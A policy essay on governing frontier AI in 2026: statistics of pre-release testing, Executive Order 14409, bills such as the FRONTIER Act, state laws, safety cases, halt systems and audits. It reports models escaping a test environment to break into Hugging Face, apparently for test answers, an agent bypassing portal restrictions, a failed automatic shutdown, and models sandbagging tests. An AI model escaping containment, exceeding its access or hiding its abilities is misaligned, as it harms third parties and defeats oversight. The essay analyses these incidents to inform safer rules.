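A model over the threshold does not always have to be withheld. Testers can switch the safeguards back on and try to break them. If the safeguards hold, the developer can release the model to the public. If they fail, the developer might still give it to trusted partners. Refusing any release makes sense when giving even a small group of users access would be too risky, or when the developer wants to publish the weights, which it could never take back.

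### Why finding nothing proves little

A model that writes a working attack has shown that it can. A model that fails has shown much less. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts on average, 300 attempts will all fail about 74 per cent of the time, so most testers who stopped there would report that the model lacked the ability. An attacker who made 5,000 attempts would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success. As a rule of thumb, at 95 per cent confidence, n failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3/n. Three hundred failures rule out rates above 1 per cent, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1 per cent.

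This calculation assumes that the tester gets as much out of the model as an attacker will, which is optimistic because someone may build a better scaffold after release. Testers also have to use stand-ins for some dangers, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks in place of making a real pathogen. Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. A model might also recognise a test and perform below its ability. Training it on a few correct solutions can bring out a skill it did not show, but testers cannot be sure this always works.

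A regulator can allow for these errors by setting the threshold below the level it considers dangerous. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous models but also delays more of the harmless ones.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

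Under the voluntary framework that the order told agencies to design, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners"
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and a public one. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

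Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even if the NSA finds that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers, the order gives it no power to delay the release. Developers also don't have to submit their models for testing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the review could miss dangerous models: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. The order also provided no new money for testing.

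The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the threshold. A French or Canadian developer would also have to hand an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency, and its own government might object.

### A framework that nobody published

The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know,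 including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI, which tests American models.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that selected technology companies previewed the framework in August, while smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy helps the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says.

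The review does not cover open-weight models, according to Cloud Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外* (2026), a Japanese column that calls the exemption strange. It is strange, because testing before release matters most when the release can't be undone. One possible reason for the exemption is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a developer such as Moonshot would be unlikely to give the NSA a copy before release.

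The best-documented case of government involvement in a release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June and July, came before the framework was finished. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the latest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Without a published framework or a list of reviewed models, outsiders have no good way to tell how often officials have used the process or whether a test has ever changed a release.

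### Whether this is already licensing

The case for calling the scheme a licence rests on what happened to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. In July, Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, spoke of having "tools at our disposal" when describing what could happen to companies that do not follow the pathway in the June executive order, according to S&P Global. A developer's lawyer would reasonably take his remark as advice to follow the pathway voluntarily.

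By 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had called the scheme involuntary pre-approval in practice, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, reached much the same conclusion, so the complaint is more than partisan. *License to model* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks for the same reason.

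The evidence comes from two companies in one month, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, however many times officials have acted, a company with a billion-dollar product has an incentive to cooperate if it believes it could lose the product by refusing.

Calling the present arrangement "licensing" overstates the protections it gives developers. They cannot read the criteria, expect a decision by some date or appeal a refusal, as applicants for an ordinary licence usually can. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore recommends that Congress pass a statute, which would bind the next administration as well as this one.

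### Proposals to make review binding

On 10 June, Dario Amodei called for third parties to test frontier models and for the government to have "the power to block or deter deployment", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that he modelled this on the Federal Aviation Administration, since aircraft must pass technical inspections before they carry passengers. The comparison fits the order of testing and release but not the state of the science, because aviation inspectors know what makes a wing fail, while AI testers are still working out what to measure.

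The House has moved furthest. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with four colleagues. The draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that include their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft would establish CAISI in statute, with a director in charge of evaluations. The draft's main sanctions are fines.

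Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the core of the earlier draft, with an emergency authority added and the sections on matters such as the workforce removed. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

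Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block models it judges unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the three had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell had her own framework by October.

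| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Power over the model | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | more than 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | a government agency, after outside tests | block or withdraw it | judicial safeguards, details open |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | the developer sets thresholds, outsiders audit | fines of up to $1 million a day | no release order to appeal |
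| FRONTIER Act | more than 10^26 operations and an imminent catastrophic risk | the Commerce Secretary | suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | hearing, then federal courts |
| Senate negotiators' draft | the most advanced capabilities | the government, tester undecided | block release | federal court |

Anthropic's version has the lowest compute trigger and comes closest to a true pre-release test. The government could act against a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's framework would have the agency review at least once a year which developers are covered. This is one company's proposal, and Anthropic would be among the first companies it applied to.

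A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

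The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the procedure. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI development spending, must hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" that can see its unredacted records at any time. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

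The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Helping someone build a weapon counts only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available". This condition resembles the stricter of Hoefer's two standards, under which a government restricts a model only for what the model adds to existing tools.

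The Secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days, on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Every order must state its basis and what would end it. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation per day.

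If this had been law in June 2026, Lutnick would have had to explain what made Fable 5 dangerous and what Anthropic should do about it. He might still have obtained the shutdown, because a 45-day provisional order would have covered the eighteen days it lasted.

The procedure works more like an emergency brake than a test before release. A developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the day it deploys the model, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to deploy. The verifier assesses whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

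The compute trigger is a bigger weakness. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill would not treat those as frontier models, whatever they could do. According to the summary, officials could raise the threshold by rule, but it mentions no power to lower it. They would need that power because algorithms are improving about sixfold a year, so it takes less and less compute to train a model with the same capabilities.

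A model trained with little compute could also fall outside the bill's protections. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. A Secretary could avoid that procedure by showing that the model was below the compute threshold, or by citing another ground, as Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply whatever authority an administration uses, so that neither approach would avoid them.

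Both House texts would also override some state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would bar new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

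### China's filing system

China already has something close to pre-release approval for public chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves and ask for changes, and companies generally complete the filing before they launch. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025.

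The accompanying technical standard requires a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones, so a company cannot pass by having it refuse everything.

The listed risks are mostly about content, starting with material that threatens state power or the socialist system, followed by discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computers. Models that a company uses only internally, or offers only abroad, don't need to file. The system therefore shows that a government can run hundreds of models through a compulsory check, but not that it can find dangerous capabilities this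 way.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites China as a warning, saying that a registration process there became a licensing regime. It fears that an American administration could begin with reasonable safety conditions and later demand concessions on speech. The grounds on which officials may refuse a model therefore matter as much as the test.

### Objections, and designs that might answer them

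Review delays releases, and *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, argues that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The best open-weight model trailed the leading models by about three months in December 2026, so a 30-day wait before every public release would use up roughly a third of that lead. Officials could reduce the loss by testing early versions while the developer is still finishing the model. A law could also let the developer release the model if the agency has not objected by a deadline. That would keep officials punctual, but an understaffed agency would then clear dangerous models by default.

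Secrecy is easier to fix. A government can publish the abilities it tests for, the thresholds and the procedure, and keep only the questions classified. Developers would then know what standard their models had to meet, but could not train them on the answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions, and the same argument could apply to secret test results.

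Large companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a licensing regime could protect incumbents from competition, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting that. If a full set of tests cost $10 million, it would be 1 per cent of a billion-dollar research budget but twice the whole budget of a company with $5 million. The federal proposals use revenue and spending thresholds to exempt small developers, but this also exempts a small company with a cheap and dangerous model. A public institute that tested such models free of charge would help with both problems, though it would need far more staff.

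Critics on both sides worry about political misuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, expiry dates and reports to Congress would make such favouritism harder to hide in an emergency order. They would not cover the choice of trusted partners, which needs its own published criteria.

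American courts may require some of these protections anyway. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that restricting the release of an open model, or access to a model through an API, would be a prior restraint under the First Amendment, although they think weights themselves are probably not protected speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor had to justify a ban, any ban before a court ruling was brief, and the court ruled promptly. The FRONTIER Act's hearing also puts the burden on the government, but a judge might not consider 45 days brief.

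The hardest objection to answer by drafting a better law is that the tests are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that the framework relies on things that do not exist yet, including evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and of AI that improves itself, and a supply of certified assessors. According to the critique, these will take years to build, and Congress could override state laws long before the replacement works.

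Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to favour the developer. To counter this, the bill requires verifiers to have a government licence and calls for a yearly report to Congress on their independence from the industry.

A second team of testers would catch some of the dangerous abilities that the first team missed. If each team had a 60 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability, and they worked independently, both would miss it only 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). In practice the figure would be higher, because teams that use the same tools and token budget tend to miss the same things.

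## Continuing duties on the developer

Testing before release cannot help with a model that its developer never plans to release, or with an ability that appears only after release. Some scholars would therefore regulate the company that develops the models, or the whole system, meaning a model together with the tools and software around it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. This approach, known as entity regulation, can impose duties from before the first training run until the company deletes the weights. It can also cover matters that belong to no single model, such as who may stop a training run.

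### Options beyond a single test

Goemans and colleagues would keep testing models but change what testers try to find out. Testers cannot try every future scaffold, so it is more useful to estimate what an attacker with a given budget and amount of time, such as a criminal group with $50,000 and a month, could get out of the model. The estimate changes as computing gets cheaper and new techniques appear, so the developer has to update it after release.

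A developer can learn when to repeat the test by monitoring after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new ways to improve a model's performance. If a student publishes a scaffold that doubles a model's success at finding software flaws, the developer can rerun its tests with that scaffold and tighten its classifiers if the result crosses a threshold. Developers may also be able to forecast some gains. Forecasting looks more promising for extra inference compute than for scaffolds, because extra compute improves results along fairly regular curves.

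Repeated testing would matter even more if models kept learning while in use. Most current models keep the same weights after release, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, a model could pass a test and behave differently three months later.

Rules for systems would put duties on companies that build products around someone else's model. Most such products, like a language-learning app, add little to what the model can already do. But a third-party coding assistant can be far more capable than the model inside it, and its builder is the one who knows how the scaffold (the software around the model) works and can test it. The main difficulty for a regulator is finding, among thousands of builders, the few whose products add substantially to the model's capabilities.

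Entity rules would require the developer to have reporting channels, safety staff and committees with real authority. The developer might have to review a model again before letting it reason for much longer. The strictest version would require the developer to register or obtain authorisation. Goemans and colleagues admit that such licensing may protect incumbents. They see entity rules as a foundation for more specific ones. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which these rules would cover and which would gain if other companies shared the responsibility.

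### An accident before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to find out the most they could do. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that month, and a stronger research prototype that the company later said it never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

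Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later.

A rule tied to public release would have required nothing of OpenAI for the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol did go through a restricted release that involved the government, but this test used it with reduced safeguards, unlike the version on sale.

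Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular claim that the models had "gone rogue" because they think it shifts the blame from the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from poor containment and deployment, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release.

This supports putting duties on the developer, since an inspector can examine a test environment without first deciding how capable a model is. But whether the environment contains a model depends partly on how capable that model is. The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and a weaker model might have stayed inside the same environment. The developer has to build the containment before it knows how capable the model is, because the test is meant to measure that.

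Ordinary internal use can reveal problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A ban on internal use until a model has passed every test would have prevented OpenAI from discovering these failures. A better rule would let a few people use the model under close monitoring and require the company to act on what they find.

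### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have put continuing duties on large developers. California's SB 53 came first, and legislators in New York and Illinois borrowed much of it. The final version of New York's RAISE Act was signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

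| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | over $500 million | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| Main duties | publish a safety framework and reports on new models; protect whistleblowers | publish a safety framework and reports on new models; disclose ownership | publish a safety framework and reports on new models; protect whistleblowers |
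| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | none | none | yearly from 2028 |

New York's version was once much stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that they also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection. But New York did create an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large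 developers must file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they share the cost of administering this duty.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005 per cent, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million. A company is more likely to worry about publicity, or about what its reports could reveal to someone who later sues.

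Parts of the state laws apply inside the company. In Illinois, a developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The developer must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of its assessments of those risks, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California imposes a similar duty. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier text of the bill defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment".

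Yet the Hugging Face incident might not have been reportable, even in California. Most of the state's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that its models exploited a flaw and deceived nobody. An official could answer that disguising an escape counts as deception, and that the exception doesn't apply because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape.

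The federal AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Developers would have to report events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July incident happened during structured testing. The sponsors cited the incident when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft predates the disclosure.

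Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report whenever a model leaves the environment they set for it, whether or not anyone is hurt, much as airlines report near misses. Officials would receive many trivial reports, so they might ask for a short form within days and a full investigation only in serious cases.

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident can still leave a long delay, as with Claude Haiku's false tip to the Philadelphia police. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. If OpenAI also didn't notice until September, a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the delay.

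### Making safety cases a duty

OpenAI has since adopted several measures that lawmakers could turn into duties. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, since each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

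A safety case for the July test might have started with the claim that the test would harm nobody outside OpenAI. The supporting claims would have been that the models could not reach the internet, that monitors would notice quickly if they did, and that staff could then stop them. Each claim would have needed its own evidence, such as a report by engineers who had tried to break out of the test environment. A reviewer could have asked whether anyone had tested that environment with a model that was good at finding unknown flaws.

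The reviewer should also check how the claims depend on one another:

chance of an uncontrolled escape = chance that containment fails × chance that the shutdown then fails

If two barriers each fail once in 100 runs, and the failures are independent, an uncontrolled escape happens once in 10,000 runs. But a model able to get past one barrier may be more likely to get past the next, and engineers under pressure may neglect both. In an incident at OpenAI in September, a model found a gap in a network filter and reached an outside chatbot, and then the automatic shutdown also failed. One incident is not enough to calculate a rate, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence that the barriers fail independently.

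After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases and have a regulator accept them before operating. An AI regulator with few experts might start with a weaker rule: the developer would have to write a safety case and show it to an auditor, but nobody would have to accept it.

### Review before internal use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release to customers. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If this became law, a developer would have to justify giving a powerful new model to thousands of employees.

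The review would not have prevented the July accident, because OpenAI was still testing the prototype. A duty to contain models therefore has to begin during research, with the review as a later check. Lawmakers would also have to define where internal use begins. A trial by twenty researchers may look like research, but a mistake can already do damage if the company runs code the model writes in its own systems. The model's access to those systems might be a better test of internal use than the number of employees using it.

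OpenAI's formal commitments are narrower than its new practice of reviewing models before internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, applies the company's risk process to externally deployed models. It extends the process to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An auditor who checked OpenAI against this document might never look at the review before internal use.

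### The power to stop a run

The September incident also shows why a halt system needs testing. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. When the automatic shutdown failed, the model kept running for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system for stopping model output. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and it stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, the output stops too. This is safer than leaving every model running when the halt system breaks, though a fault could interrupt a great deal of harmless work.

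A legal duty that mentioned only the 35 seconds would miss most of the delay:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

In September, noticing the problem, deciding to halt the job and halting it took about 15, 3 and 150 minutes respectively. With a working halt system, the total would have been just under 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent noticing and deciding. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July weekend. If they were spread evenly over 48 hours, about 110 would have happened in 19 minutes. A law could therefore set a time limit for the whole sequence, or require the system to halt a job automatically when certain alerts go off.

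The rules should also require drills of the halt system. An inspector could pick a running job without warning, order a halt and time it. Drills would have to be frequent, because even 100 successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. Some should take place while other systems are down. No halt system can undo what a model has already done or stop a copy of the weights on someone else's machines.

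### What an auditor would need to see

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as annual compliance audits, so an auditor will mainly check whether the developer follows the law and its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that auditors must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and that their pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

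An auditor who sees only the documents a company selects will learn little. Financial auditors ask the bank to confirm a company's balance, and an AI auditor similarly needs evidence that the company's safety staff did not prepare. To check OpenAI's claim that Control Room connects every research job, for example, an auditor could look for jobs that are listed in the software that assigns work to the chips but missing from Control Room. The auditor would also need the raw alerts, records of how staff responded to them, and a chance to talk to engineers without a manager present.

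Because a framework may promise very little, the auditor also needs an outside standard for judging it. The criteria Stelling and colleagues used to rate company frameworks are a starting point. They come from risk management in other high-risk industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises its decisions.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved in the July incident. They were to publish their findings along with the terms of their engagement and the scope of their work, so readers could see what they were not allowed to examine. An audit law could require the same disclosure. But OpenAI chose these assessors itself, and only after the incident.

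### What an insurer would price

Lawmakers could go further and make developers buy insurance. An insurer would then have its own money at stake in judging their precautions. It would set a price roughly as follows:

premium = chance of a claim × average size of a claim + costs + a margin for uncertainty

A 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $500 million claim adds $5 million to the premium, and a 1 in 1,000 chance adds $500,000. Nobody has enough years of data to say which is closer for a frontier developer. Insurers would have to rely on data on near misses, such as how often models leave their test environments, how quickly staff stop them, and what share of escapes reach another company. California's emergency office will publish yearly anonymised summaries of incidents from 2027, but the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow to cover many of the near misses an insurer would want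 to count.

Large losses could also occur at the same time. A car insurer can expect most of its customers not to crash on the same day, whereas one fault in a popular model could injure people at hundreds of hospitals at once. American nuclear law requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance, and all operators to share the cost of an accident that exceeds it, up to a limit. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to care about their rivals' containment, but it would be small because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

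Insurance also depends on who can sue. If product liability law gives the victims of an AI-assisted attack no claim against the developer, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge a careless developer more.

### Small companies with strong models

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI laboratory, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product, and a company without sales cannot reach a $500 million revenue threshold however capable its models are. New York's earlier definition of a large developer was based on computing power and might have covered such a laboratory, but the state replaced it with California's revenue test. A threshold based on research spending would be better, because a company has to spend money on a frontier model long before it earns any.

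California and New York require any developer of a frontier model to report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. However, both states define a frontier model by a training-compute threshold, and a small company can stay below it. The company can then make up some of the difference in capability by using more compute when the model runs. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

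Lowering the revenue threshold for every duty would impose a full audit on companies that can barely afford one. A state could instead require incident reports and basic containment from everyone who trains a powerful model.

### When an audit becomes paperwork

A company can comply with a safety law on paper without becoming safer. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors and concluded that the people who prepared it had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

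AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model that has run for months without trouble. Unannounced drills and attempts to break out of the test environment are harder to reduce to paperwork, because the developer can fail them in front of the auditor. They also take time away from research. OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls after the July incident, but a company that has not had an accident may be less willing to do so.

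### Foreign developers and published weights

An Illinois official has little hope of inspecting a laboratory in Beijing or collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. New York limits its law to models developed or operated in the state. A foreign developer that sells access to customers there could lose that business, but one that only publishes weights may have no business there to lose.

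Once a model's weights are public, other people can run it, and duties on those operators become more useful. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, companies that build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. This would spread OpenAI's burden more widely, but it would also cover American companies that host Chinese models.

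Goemans and colleagues also consider monitoring by cloud companies. A company could look for suspicious content together with a sudden rise in computing, and inspect selected records only when both appeared and the customer had no verified reason for the work. This might reveal large-scale searches for software flaws. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be affordable or compatible with privacy law, and an attacker with private chips would avoid it.

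Containment is still possible without the developer's help, because any organisation can practise it on its own computers, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. They quote a warning in Moonshot's release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advises users to state explicitly any limits they need an agent to stay within. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines would also have to enforce those limits, for instance by keeping the agent off the network that controls its drug pumps.
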